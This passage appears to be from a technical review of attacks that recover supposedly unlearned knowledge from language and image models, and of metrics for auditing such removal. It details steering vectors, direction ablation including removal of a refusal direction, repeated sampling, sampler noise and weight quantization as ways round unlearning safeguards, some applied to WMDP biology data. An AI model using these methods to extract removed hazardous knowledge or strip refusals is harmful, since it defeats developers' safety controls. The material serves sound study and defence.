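*Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov et al., 2024) introduced anonymised steering. The attacker starts with a question such as "Who is Harry Potter's best male friend?" and replaces the name with names unrelated to the novels, as in "Who is Thomas Baker's best male friend?" The altered questions have the same grammar and call for the same kind of answer, so subtracting their average hidden state from that of the original question should leave mostly what the model associates with Harry Potter.

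For a question $Q$ with $N$ anonymised versions $Q_1^*, \dots, Q_N^*$, the steering vector at layer $l$ is

$$s_l = h_l(Q) - \frac{h_l(Q_1^*) + \dots + h_l(Q_N^*)}{N},$$

where $h_l$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. The attacker adds $c$ times this vector to the hidden state while the model generates that token, and then lets it continue on its own. Earlier research had found that the first token has a strong influence on the rest of an answer.

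Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, the first for the form of the question and the second for its link to the novels. Unlearning has left a faint link, so the real question gives (5, 1) and the anonymised ones average (5, 0). The difference is (0, 1), and with $c = 2$ the steered state is (5, 3), which triples the link and leaves the form of the question unchanged. If unlearning had removed the link entirely, the real question would also give (5, 0) and steering would do nothing.

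Seyitoğlu and colleagues tried this on the public Who's Harry Potter model with 62 short questions. They made 5 to 25 replacements for each name or place, set $c$ to 2, and steered just before the last layer. They wanted the right answer to become the most common, so that an attacker who did not know it could identify it. For each question they sampled 2,000 answers and scored each answer by how often its most frequent word appeared across the samples, ignoring words such as "the".

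They measured success with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.98 for the original Llama 2, 0.75 for the unlearned model, and 0.92 for the unlearned model with steering. Steering therefore recovered about three quarters of the lost AUC, which is not the same as the share of questions answered. For a few questions, steering made the right answer less frequent.

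The attack needs the unlearned weights and the question, but not the original model or the answer. However, the experimenters compared several strengths and layers, which requires known answers, so an attacker without any might do somewhat worse.

The method failed on narrower subjects. On 40 TOFU questions about two invented authors, steering left the frequency of the right answer unchanged or lowered it in almost every case. Seyitoğlu and colleagues also tested ROME, an editing method that overwrites one fact at a time, such as a person's mother tongue. Steering moved the model away from the false answer that ROME had inserted, but it spread the probability over many tokens and did not bring back the true answer. In two examples the true answer was among the more likely tokens, which the researchers attributed to the person's name, since a Finnish name suggests Finnish citizenship.

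Their explanation is that Harry Potter is a broad subject. A model can connect Harry to his best friend through their school, their adventures and many articles, so steering it towards the novels in general restores many links to the answer. But it learned an invented author's birthplace from little more than one sentence, so steering it towards that author does not help.

This may be right, but the three tests also used different models and removal methods. Anonymised steering suits Who's Harry Potter especially well because the steering vector amplifies the difference between Harry Potter and an anonymous person. Training on text that replaced the novels' names with substitutes had weakened that same difference.

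### Steering against the unlearning itself

A later experiment used a different vector to recover facts about the authors profiled in TOFU. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated the biographies into four more languages and fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, on them. They then made each model unlearn two of the 200 authors by training it to prefer "I don't know" to the true answers.

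To find the steering vector, they went back to the model before unlearning and made a copy of it unlearn some other authors. They ran the two models on the same English questions about those other authors and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. The average difference at layer $l$, scaled to length 1, is $g_l$, the direction in which unlearning moves the hidden state. They steered the unlearned model the opposite way:

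$$h_l \leftarrow h_l - \alpha\,\lVert h_l \rVert\, g_l.$$

The factor $\lVert h_l \rVert$ is the length of the hidden state, so $\alpha$ sets the size of the push relative to that length. They applied the push in three consecutive layers.

This steering recovered about 50% of the lost score on Qwen and 90% on Gemma. Random vectors of the same strength gave much smaller and less consistent gains. A vector computed from English questions also restored part of the knowledge in the other languages, most clearly in Chinese. Xiang and colleagues chose the strength and the number of layers based on results on the forget set itself, so the figures are an upper bound on what an attacker could recover this way.

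The attack needs the original model, but its success is still good evidence that the unlearned model contains the facts. The vector came from questions about other authors and was the same for every question, so it could not have contained the two authors' birthplaces or book titles. The result also weakens the explanation based on breadth. At least in these models, facts about a single invented author can survive unlearning, and steering can recover them if the vector points away from the effect of unlearning rather than towards the author.

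### Removing a direction

Instead of adding a vector, an attacker can remove a direction that the unlearning introduced. If $r$ is a vector of length 1, the operation is

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h \cdot r)\,r.$$

The product $h \cdot r$ measures how far the hidden state extends along $r$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes that component entirely, and setting $\alpha = 0.5$ removes half of it.

The strength matters because the hidden state may have had a component along that direction before the edit. Suppose it was (2, 1), and unlearning added (0, 8) to make it (2, 9). Removing the whole second coordinate gives (2, 0), which loses the original 1, while removing too little leaves part of the edit in place.

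Two small experiments in 2026 used direction removal. The first attacked the Llama 2 model in which LUNAR had redirected answers about PISTOL's contracts, the same model that reinforcement learning partly restored. The experimenter compared the original matrix with the one LUNAR had retrained and found that nearly all of the change lay along a single direction. Removing that direction made the model's first answer correct for 100% of the forgotten questions. Complete recovery is expected here, because this is close to undoing the edit by hand.

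The experimenter then looked for the direction without using the original model. For this attack, they subtracted the average hidden state for other questions, which the model answered, from the average for forgotten questions, which it refused, at each of the model's 32 layers. The difference was by far the largest at layer 22, the layer that LUNAR had edited. It pointed almost the same way as the direction found from the weights, with a cosine of 0.988, where 1 means the same direction.

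Removing half of this component raised the share of correct first answers from about 5% to 45%. Removing more produced garbled text, and removing less produced plausible but wrong answers. An attacker would notice the garbled text, but would need some known answers to recognise the wrong ones. A single direction shared by every question cannot encode a long list of contract dates, so the recovered answers must have come from the weights.

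The second experiment covered six versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had unlearned the biology part of WMDP. RMU, NPO and GradDiff each produced one version. RMU and NPO each produced another when combined with ILU, an addition meant to make the removal survive later fine-tuning. The sixth came from IDK-AP, which trains the model to answer "I don't know" on the forget set and keep its other answers. Before unlearning, the model answered 73.2% of the questions correctly.

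For each version, the experimenter ran the original and unlearned models on forget-set prompts and removed the direction of the average difference between their hidden states. The score rose from 28.0% to 53.9% after RMU, closing 57% of the gap, but only from 34.9% to 42.1% after IDK-AP, closing 19%. The attack closed 61% of the gap for RMU with ILU and 64% for NPO, but the NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so it is doubtful that anyone could have extracted the information from it. Neither GradDiff nor NPO with ILU showed confirmed recovery.

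Random directions and a matched control direction did not significantly raise the scores, and general knowledge stayed about the same. For unlearning methods other than RMU and its variant, the figures are the best of 16 combinations of layer and averaging method, so they are somewhat optimistic.

The same experiment tested whether the models were merely refusing to answer. Earlier research had found that a single direction in the hidden states controls refusal in many chat models, and researchers can find it by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. This test was not valid in five of the six models. Three wrote text too broken to judge, the IDK-AP model no longer refused harmful requests at all, and the direction only partly controlled refusal in the RMU model.

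In the remaining model, RMU with ILU, removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 98% to 0% but recovered no biology knowledge (the 95% confidence interval excluded gains above 1.4 percentage points). This fits how the methods work, since LUNAR redirects hidden states towards refusal, so comparing refused and answered questions identifies the edit, whereas RMU uses a random direction unrelated to refusal.

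The next table lists what each attack needed besides the unlearned weights.

| Unlearned model | How the attacker found the vector or direction | Original model needed? | Forget-set material used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | Real question minus anonymised versions | No | Questions; answers to compare settings | AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.92 |
| Two models trained on TOFU | Effect of unlearning other authors | Yes | Answers to tune the strength | 50% and 90% of the loss recovered |
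| LUNAR | Refused questions minus answered ones | No | Questions; answers to tune the strength | 45% of answers correct |
| LUNAR | Change in the weights | Yes | None | 100% of answers correct |
| Six WMDP biology models | Unlearned model compared with the original | Yes | Prompts; test answers to pick the best setting | 19% to 64% of the gap closed in four models |
| RMU with ILU | Harmful requests minus harmless ones | No | None | No recovery |

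### The same subtraction as a measurement

Anonymised steering starts from a difference between hidden states, which an auditor can also study without attacking the model. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) compute a difference vector for each of many questions on a subject and measure how similar the vectors are. They argue that if a model knows the subject, replacing the subject's names should change the hidden state in a similar way each time. If the model doesn't know it, the changes should point in many directions, which they call fragmentation.

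For question $i$ the difference is

$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(a_i^{(k)}),$$

where $a_i^{(1)}, \dots, a_i^{(K)}$ are anonymised versions of $q_i$. The formula matches the one for steering, but here $h$ is the average hidden state over the whole text, and the text includes the answer as well as the question. The measurement therefore requires question-answer pairs from the forget set. It does not require the original model, and the unlearned model does not have to generate anything.

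One measure of agreement is an entropy. Put $n$ difference vectors into the rows of a matrix $Z$ and compute

$$M = \frac{ZZ^\top}{\operatorname{tr}(ZZ^\top)}, \qquad S_2 = -\log_2 \operatorname{tr}(M^2),$$

where tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If every vector has length 1, this reduces to

$$S_2 = -\log_2 \frac{1 + (n-1)\,\overline{\cos^2}}{n},$$

where $\overline{\cos^2}$ is the average squared cosine of the angle between two vectors. The entropy is 0 when all the vectors lie along one line and $\log_2 n$ when they are all perpendicular.

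To measure scatter, Peleg and colleagues divide the vectors into ten batches, average each batch and scale the averages to length 1. One measure is the mean squared distance between pairs of these averages, which equals 2 minus twice their mean cosine. The other is 1 minus the mean squared cosine. The table applies the entropy and both scatter measures to pairs of vectors.

| Pair of vectors | Cosine | Entropy $S_2$ | Squared distance | 1 minus squared cosine |
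|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

In the second row, the squared cosine is 0.36, so the entropy is $-\log_2(1.36/2) \approx 0.56$. The last row shows a weakness of the entropy and the cosine version, which give two opposite vectors the same value as two identical ones. Only the squared distance differs between the two cases. With three perpendicular vectors, the entropy would rise to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$.

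### Telling Harry Potter from invented authors

Peleg and colleagues first tested whether the measures distinguish a subject that models have learned from one they could not have learned. They compared 96 question-answer pairs about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's invented authors, using ten chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. None of the models had trained on TOFU, and all scored 0% on its questions.

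At the best layer for each measure, the entropy and both versions of scatter were lower for Harry Potter in all ten models. The mean squared distance was lower by 1.20 on average, a large difference given that the squared distance between perpendicular vectors is 2 on this scale. Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) was 21.5 for the cosine version, and values above 0.8 usually count as large.

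The size of that effect depends heavily on the choice of layer, and Peleg and colleagues picked the layer that best separated these same two subjects. When they used a fixed depth, four fifths of the way through each model, $d$ for the cosine version fell to 1.65. In a separate check that varied the number of batches, $d$ was 0.49 with ten batches, which was not statistically significant. At layer 18, two of the Qwen models even had more cosine scatter for Harry Potter than for the invented authors.

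The separation also has a simpler possible explanation. The Harry Potter questions are about one fictional world, and the experimenters always used the same replacement for each name, such as Alex Ryden for Harry Potter and Crystal Academy for Hogwarts. The TOFU questions are about many authors, each with a different replacement name. Repeatedly swapping the same pair of names would produce similar difference vectors even in a model with no knowledge of either.

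Peleg and colleagues repeated the test with more questions about Harry Potter and with questions about Star Wars, both as known subjects. The results for both differed significantly from those for TOFU, but each known subject was again a single fictional world, and the unknown subject was still the same set of authors. A fairer test would ask a model the same TOFU questions before and after it learned the biographies.

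The measure also has no natural cut-off. At layer 18, the squared-distance scatter for the invented authors was 0.89 in Gemma-7B, while the scatter for Harry Potter was 1.15 in Qwen2.5-7B. An auditor with only one number from one model could not tell which kind of subject it came from.

### Whether scatter predicts recovery

In the second test, Peleg and colleagues checked whether the measures predict which unlearned models an attack can restore. They used five methods to make three language models unlearn Harry Potter, Star Wars or William Shakespeare, ran four attacks on the results, and calculated rank correlations over 44 or 45 unlearned models. A rank correlation is +1 if two quantities rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

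| Attack | Measure | Rank correlation with attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Five example questions and answers in the prompt | Scatter, squared distance | −0.51 |
| Five example questions and answers in the prompt | Scatter, cosine version | −0.50 |
| Anonymised steering | Entropy of the difference vectors | +0.48 |
| An optimised string of tokens after the question | Entropy of the ordinary hidden states | +0.45 |
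| Guessing which texts were in the forget set | Any | None significant |

Models with more scatter were harder to restore with examples in the prompt, as the theory predicts, but models with higher entropy were easier to restore with steering or an optimised string. Peleg and colleagues suggest that examples work only if the knowledge still forms one coherent direction, while the other two attacks can work when it is more dispersed. They inferred this from the correlations and did not test it, so an auditor cannot yet say whether a fragmented model is safer without specifying the attack.

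The attack scores are also unreliable. Examples in the prompt changed accuracy by at most 3 questions in 25, so there was hardly any recovery to predict. The experimenters tried the optimised string on only five questions per model. It succeeded on none of them in the original models and on as many as five in the unlearned ones, so its success rate cannot simply measure how much a model knows.

A badly damaged model can also look knowledgeable by this measure, because lower scatter is supposed to indicate more knowledge. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, the Qwen model's text had no overlap with the reference answers, yet its scatter fell from the original model's 0.53 to 0.28.

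Scatter might still be useful as a first screen if an auditor is worried about examples in the prompt, compares many unlearned versions of one model, and checks that they still write normally. Even then, a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rank. An auditor cannot use scatter to certify that knowledge is gone, because there is no threshold for doing so. Peleg and colleagues describe low scatter as a warning sign and high scatter only as grounds for more confidence.

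### Comparing the unlearned model with the original

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) measures how far unlearning moves a model's hidden states, which requires both the original and the unlearned model. Its main measure uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of hidden states varies most. Xu and colleagues take the original model's two main directions at each layer, measure how far unlearning has moved the hidden states in that plane, and average the distance over all layers.

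They applied gradient ascent to the language model Yi-6B for 100 successive removal requests, at three learning rates. They then briefly fine-tuned each resulting model on the forget set, which consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code. The original model was 78.9% accurate on that set.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Average PCA distance | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
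| Lowest | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| Middle | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| Highest | 0.0% | 133.2 | 2.1% |

The PCA distance indicates that the middle model would recover completely and the last one hardly at all, while the accuracy after unlearning gives little indication of this. But the last model had also lost nearly all its accuracy on the retain set, and its hidden states had moved almost as far on that set, so the large distance shows that the model was badly damaged, not that the removal succeeded.

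Xu and colleagues found one case that looked more like targeted removal. They combined gradient ascent with training on the retain set and changed only selected weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.8%, and relearning from the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. The average distance was 11.8, about the same as for the middle model in the table, which recovered completely after training on the forget set. Models at similar distances can therefore recover to very different degrees, depending on the data available for relearning.

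Peleg and colleagues compared their measures with three of Xu and colleagues' on 53 or 54 models. Scatter correlated more strongly with recovery through examples in the prompt (0.57 against 0.38, ignoring the sign) and slightly more strongly with recovery through steering (0.45 against 0.43). Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure from Xu and colleagues that scores the similarity of two models' hidden states from 0 to 1, correlated most strongly with recovery through the optimised string. Peleg and colleagues had deleted their unlearned models before this comparison, so they measured newly trained copies and paired those measurements with the old models' attack scores.

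CKA's one advantage in that comparison was that its correlation was positive for all four attacks, between 0.31 and 0.43, although only two were statistically significant. Unlearned models that still resembled the original more closely tended to be easier to restore. A developer has both models and can measure this resemblance, but an outside auditor may have only the unlearned one.

### Comparing with a model that never learned the data

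Unlearning starts from the original model and aims to match a model trained without the forget set. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) use both models in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. Activation patching inserts a hidden state from one model into another while the second model runs. They feed the original model a question with its true answer, replace its hidden state at one layer with that of the model trained without the forget set, and record how much the log-probability of the answer drops. They then do the same with the unlearned model's hidden state.

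If the unlearned model has lost the fact, its hidden state should lower the log-probability as much as the never-trained model's does. If the fact is still there, the original model can read it from the transplanted state, and the log-probability hardly changes. Write $\Delta_l^{\text{never}}$ and $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ for the two drops at layer $l$. The unlearning depth score is

$$\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{never}} \, \rho_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{never}}}, \qquad \rho_l = \frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{never}}} \text{ (limited to between 0 and 1)},$$

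summed over the layers where the never-trained model's state makes a noticeable difference. Suppose that the drops at one layer are 2.0 for the never-trained model and 0.5 for the unlearned one, and that both are 1.0 at a second layer. The ratios are 0.25 and 1, so the score is $(0.5 + 1.0)/3.0 = 0.5$. A score of 0 means that the fact is intact, and 1 means that it is as absent as in the never-trained model.

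Lee, Kim and Jo compared this depth score with 19 others on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU. They tested whether each score could distinguish models trained on the forget set from models that were not, and whether it stayed stable in 150 unlearned models after quantization or brief relearning. The depth score ranked first, with 0.951 out of 1, and CKA ranked last, with 0.051. This does not refute Xu and colleagues' comparison, because they used CKA to compare unlearned models with the original model, while Lee, Kim and Jo used it to compare them with the model never trained on the forget set.

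Another way to look for a fact inside a model is to train a decoder on its hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains one at each layer using part of the forget set, then tests it by generating answers to the rest. On TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, the hidden states still contained information that the unlearned models no longer output. A decoder can recover answers even from a model that fails every multiple-choice question. The decoder may also learn what typical answers look like, so its score is most informative when compared with that of an identical decoder on a never-trained model.

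Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tested directly whether an internal measure can predict recovery. Their score, J-Access, needs no trained decoder. It converts the hidden states in the middle and later layers into scores for every token, using an average estimate of how the remaining layers would transform them. They asked the model a question that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the name. If the model did not say the name, they checked whether part of it was among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of those layers.

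J-Access rescales the share of questions for which this happens, so that 0 is the level of a never-trained model and 1 is the level of the original. For example, if the shares were 20% for the never-trained model, 80% for the original and 62% for the unlearned model, J-Access would be $(62-20)/(80-20) = 0.7$. Among 398 public models that had unlearned part of TOFU, the median was 0.69, and 85% were above the never-trained level. The median was 0.00 for models unlearned with NPO and 1.00 for models trained simply to output "I don't know".

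To test the forecast, Song and colleagues fine-tuned selected models on some of the forgotten authors and asked about the others. They did the same with the never-trained model and subtracted its recovery rate to exclude ordinary learning. J-Access had a rank correlation of +0.35 with this extra recovery and −0.70 with the number of training steps recovery took. Among models that had passed TOFU's own forgetting test, where a screen would be most useful, the correlation with extra recovery was only +0.18.

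J-Access could not predict which facts would return, scoring 0.504 where 0.5 is chance. A person who asks a company to delete their data wants to know whether particular facts could return, and a score for the model as a whole does not show that.

The score also stopped working once models were trained against it. When Song and colleagues added a penalty for high J-Access to the unlearning procedure, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after the attack rose from 28% to 39%. The depth score from activation patching barely changed, which suggests that the training had hidden the names from J-Access without removing them. Among models not trained against either score, the depth score separated strong removal from weak. After GradDiff, 2.5% of the facts returned in models with deep removal and 80% in models with shallow removal.

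## Recovery through noise, repeated sampling and small weight changes

Many attacks give the model something that could contain the removed knowledge, such as a picture, a trained prompt or the original model's predictions. Adding random noise or rounding the model's weights supplies no information about removed subjects such as churches or Harry Potter. If either brings back what a developer removed, the knowledge almost certainly came from the unlearned model.

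Two things can weaken this conclusion. As with soft prompts, keeping the best of $n$ attempts adds up to $\log_2 n$ bits of information. A model that never learned the answer may also guess it, and more attempts give it more chances. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

For $p = 2\%$ and $k = 50$ this is $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$.

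### Noise in the image sampler

Stable Diffusion's usual sampler is deterministic, so the prompt and the starting noise fix the picture. The noise test in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* adds fresh noise after every denoising step:

$$x_{t-1} = (x_t - \alpha\,\epsilon_D) + \eta\,\epsilon.$$

The bracketed term is the ordinary step, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\eta$ sets the strength of the noise. A model that has had churches erased may steer each picture away from them, but the noise can move the picture to a point from which the model will finish it as a church.

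For each prompt, Lu and colleagues generated 24 pictures with different noise settings and used CLIP to select the one closest to the erased concept. They tested ten objects and three artistic styles, which the original model drew recognisably 78% of the time. The table compares this noise test with the attack introduced by Pham and colleagues, which uses a learned word.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | With added noise | With a learned word | Other concepts, ordinary prompt |
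|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 30.7% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 27.7% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 21.9% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 13.0% | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| Task vector (subtracts the weight change that learning the concept would cause) | 2.2% | 11.0% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| STEREO (trains against adversarial prompts) | 0.0% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 52.8% |

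Choosing one picture out of 24 supplies fewer than 5 bits of information, far too little to describe a church. The noise test recovered less than the learned word did from most models, but its successes are better evidence of leftover knowledge because the attacker supplied no pictures. It also recovered some churches that neither a learned word nor an adversarial prompt could.

Much of the effect appears with a standard amount of noise. Samplers that add this amount produced the concept in 13% to 14% of pictures after ESD-u, about 20% after ESD-x and 17% to 18% after UCE. For UCE, extra noise added only about four percentage points, and choosing among 24 pictures might account for that.

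Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that noise gives the erased concept a probability above zero. The proof assumes that the erased model still has weak signals of the concept, which is what the test is meant to establish. Gaussian noise gives every picture some tiny probability, even in a generator that has learned nothing, so only the success rate is informative.

The results help distinguish two accounts of erasure. In guidance-based avoidance, the model can still draw the concept but steers away from it. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still pushes the model towards the concept, but the model can no longer draw it and draws something similar instead. If the second account is right, the erased word should produce a consistent substitute. Models erased with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to produce one, while those erased with the two versions of ESD produced more varied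 pictures.

The distinction is less clear in other tests. STEREO resisted added noise almost completely, but it finished 21% of the pictures recognisably when the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps. The task-vector model could still fill in a masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The three methods that best resisted noise also did the most damage to other concepts, so some of their resistance may come from a general loss of ability.

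### Starting noise

Changing only the starting noise is an even milder intervention, since every user does it when asking for another picture. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, tested this on models that had unlearned nudity. They ran each of 200 prompts once with a benchmark's fixed starting noise, then 20 times with other random noise.

The overall failure rate hardly changed. After ESD, a detector flagged 28 of the 200 pictures (14.0%) and 510 of the 4,000 (12.75%). The set of failing prompts did change. Among prompts that had passed with the fixed noise, nudity returned in 7% of the new pictures after ESD, 25% after UCE and 1% after SalUn. Forget-Me-Not had the highest figure, 55%, but it had barely removed anything, failing on 152 of 200 prompts compared with 169 for the original model.

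If the failure rate of 7% per picture were the same for every prompt, 20 pictures would include at least one failure 77% of the time. A developer who tests each prompt once can therefore get a fair estimate of the average failure rate and still be wrong about which prompts are safe.

Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the problem to how unlearning samples noise during training. Only some starting points lead to the concept, and a short training run rarely samples them all. Giving those points more weight during training reduced the failures, so incomplete coverage explains at least part of the weakness.

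### Many answers to one question

A language model that picks the most probable token at every step always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Most chat services sample tokens instead, so a suppressed answer with a small probability will eventually appear if the prompt is repeated. An attacker needs only a chat window, but one who cannot recognise the right answer is left with a list of candidates. To choose among them, Seyitoğlu and colleagues looked for the most frequent answer. This method usually misses a correct answer that has only a 2% probability, because another answer is likely to appear more often.

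Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured the expected score of the best of $k$ answers:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\big],$$

where $S_j$ rates how well answer $j$ matches the truth, from 0 to 1. They sampled 200 answers to each question and averaged over all the ways of choosing $k$ of them. If $c$ of the 200 are correct and the score is simply right or wrong, the estimate is

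$$1 - \binom{200 - c}{k} \Big/ \binom{200}{k}.$$

With 4 correct answers and $k = 50$, this gives 69%, slightly more than the 64% from the earlier formula because the 50 answers are drawn without replacement.

The next table shows the results on TOFU for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. An answer counts as a leak if a second model judges that it implies the true answer.

| Model | 1 answer | Best of 16 | Best of 128 |
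|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| NPO in a two-level optimisation | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE (trains against the model's own leaking answers) | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The retrained model had never seen the forgotten biographies, yet it gave a matching answer to 62% of the questions within 128 tries. Many answers are easy to guess, such as the field an author writes about. One question from MUSE's news articles was which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the retrained model gave the correct answer, 669, within 64 tries.

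Leakage is therefore evidence of leftover knowledge only when it exceeds the retrained model's rate. At 128 answers, GradDiff exceeded that rate by 21 points and NPO by 12. The two-level version of NPO leaked less than the retrained model, so this test gives no evidence that it retained the biographies.

Reisizadeh and colleagues count RULE's near-zero leakage as a success, but a model that never learned the biographies would guess right far more often. The RULE model might avoid all plausible answers. If it doesn't, its weights must still distinguish the true answers from other guesses, because it could not avoid the true ones so consistently by chance.

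The retrained model's scores also show why an average success rate is a poor predictor of the results of repeated sampling. If every question had a 16.9% chance of being answered correctly on each try, 128 tries would almost always include a correct answer, but they did so for only 62% of questions. Some questions must have been easy to guess and others nearly impossible. Similarly, if half the questions had a 4% chance per try and the rest had none, the average would be 2%, but 50 tries would recover only 44% of the answers, compared with 64% if every question had a 2% chance.

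Leakage depended strongly on a setting called top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. On TOFU, leakage rose steeply as more answers were sampled at $p = 1$, but hardly rose at $p = 0.2$, even when the other settings made sampling highly random. This seems to be because unlearning mainly lowers the probability of the first token that reveals the answer. Once the model samples that token, it produces the rest with high confidence.

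Repeated sampling can overstate recovery on multiple-choice tests such as WMDP, because random guessing among four options finds the right letter at least once in eight tries 90% of the time. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore also had the RMU model write out its answers, and a judge model still found more leakage as the number of samples rose.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization often rounds a language model's weights from 16 bits to 4. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2024) reported that this can undo unlearning, based on tests with news articles and the Harry Potter novels from MUSE. With unlearning methods that also protect the retain set, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, which rose to 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

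The table shows the results for the novels. The first three columns measure how closely the model continues passages from the novels, on a scale of 100. The last two measure answers to questions from the retain set, which consists of fan-written pages about the series.

| Model | Passages: 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Retain set: 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
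| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original's predictions on the retain set | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| NPO, staying close to the original's predictions on the retain set | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

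The retrained model is a control that many other recovery experiments lack. Rounding did not help it continue the novels, so the passages that the unlearned models regained must have been in their weights. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) repeated the control and found that the retrained models' passage scores changed by less than half a point. The retain-set scores also suggest that rounding largely reversed the edit. After rounding, all four models whose unlearning method protected the retain set scored between 50 and 54 on it, close to the rounded original's 50.5.

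The usual explanation starts from the rounding formula. For a block of weights and $N$ bits,

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

If the largest weight is 200, the step $\Delta$ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33. At 4 bits both values round to 25, so the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to 29.7 and 32.8, so the change is largely preserved. Unlearning usually makes small changes to avoid damaging the model, and *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation for why 4-bit rounding erases them.

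This explanation is incomplete, because some weights lie near a boundary. A change from 37 to 38 crosses the boundary at 37.5, and the rounded weight jumps from 25 to 50. If the weights lie evenly between the levels, a change of 3 pushes 12% of them across a boundary and moves each of those by 25, so the average change is still 3. With billions of weights, an edit made of many small changes should therefore survive rounding fairly well.

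Yuan and Yuan (2026) make this argument in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* and trace much of the failure to how the training software stores weights. Several public unlearning programs keep them in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. A training step of 0.00001 is less than half that distance, so the software rounds the weight back to its old value after every step. Near 0.001, the numbers are close enough together that the same step moves the weight.

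Training changed only weights close to zero. On the two most widely used benchmarks, between 83% and 95% of the weights did not change. Some 4-bit formats have a wide gap around zero and round all these small weights to the same few values, which removes the edit almost completely.

To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only the storage rule, using stochastic rounding, which rounds a weight up or down at random with the odds set so that the average is correct. An update one tenth as large as the spacing between stored values moves the weight by a full spacing about one time in ten. With Llama 2 and MUSE's news articles, this change lowered the passage score after 4-bit rounding from 30.2 to 0.09.

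That comparison exaggerates the effect because the model trained with stochastic rounding had unlearned too much by then. Yuan and Yuan also stopped training earlier, at points chosen to avoid this. The 4-bit format then raised the passage score by 24.9 points under the usual storage rule and by 2.1 points under stochastic rounding. The stochastic updates were also larger overall, which probably accounts for part of the difference. With some coarser 4-bit formats, stochastic rounding reduced the recovery by only 30% to 50%.

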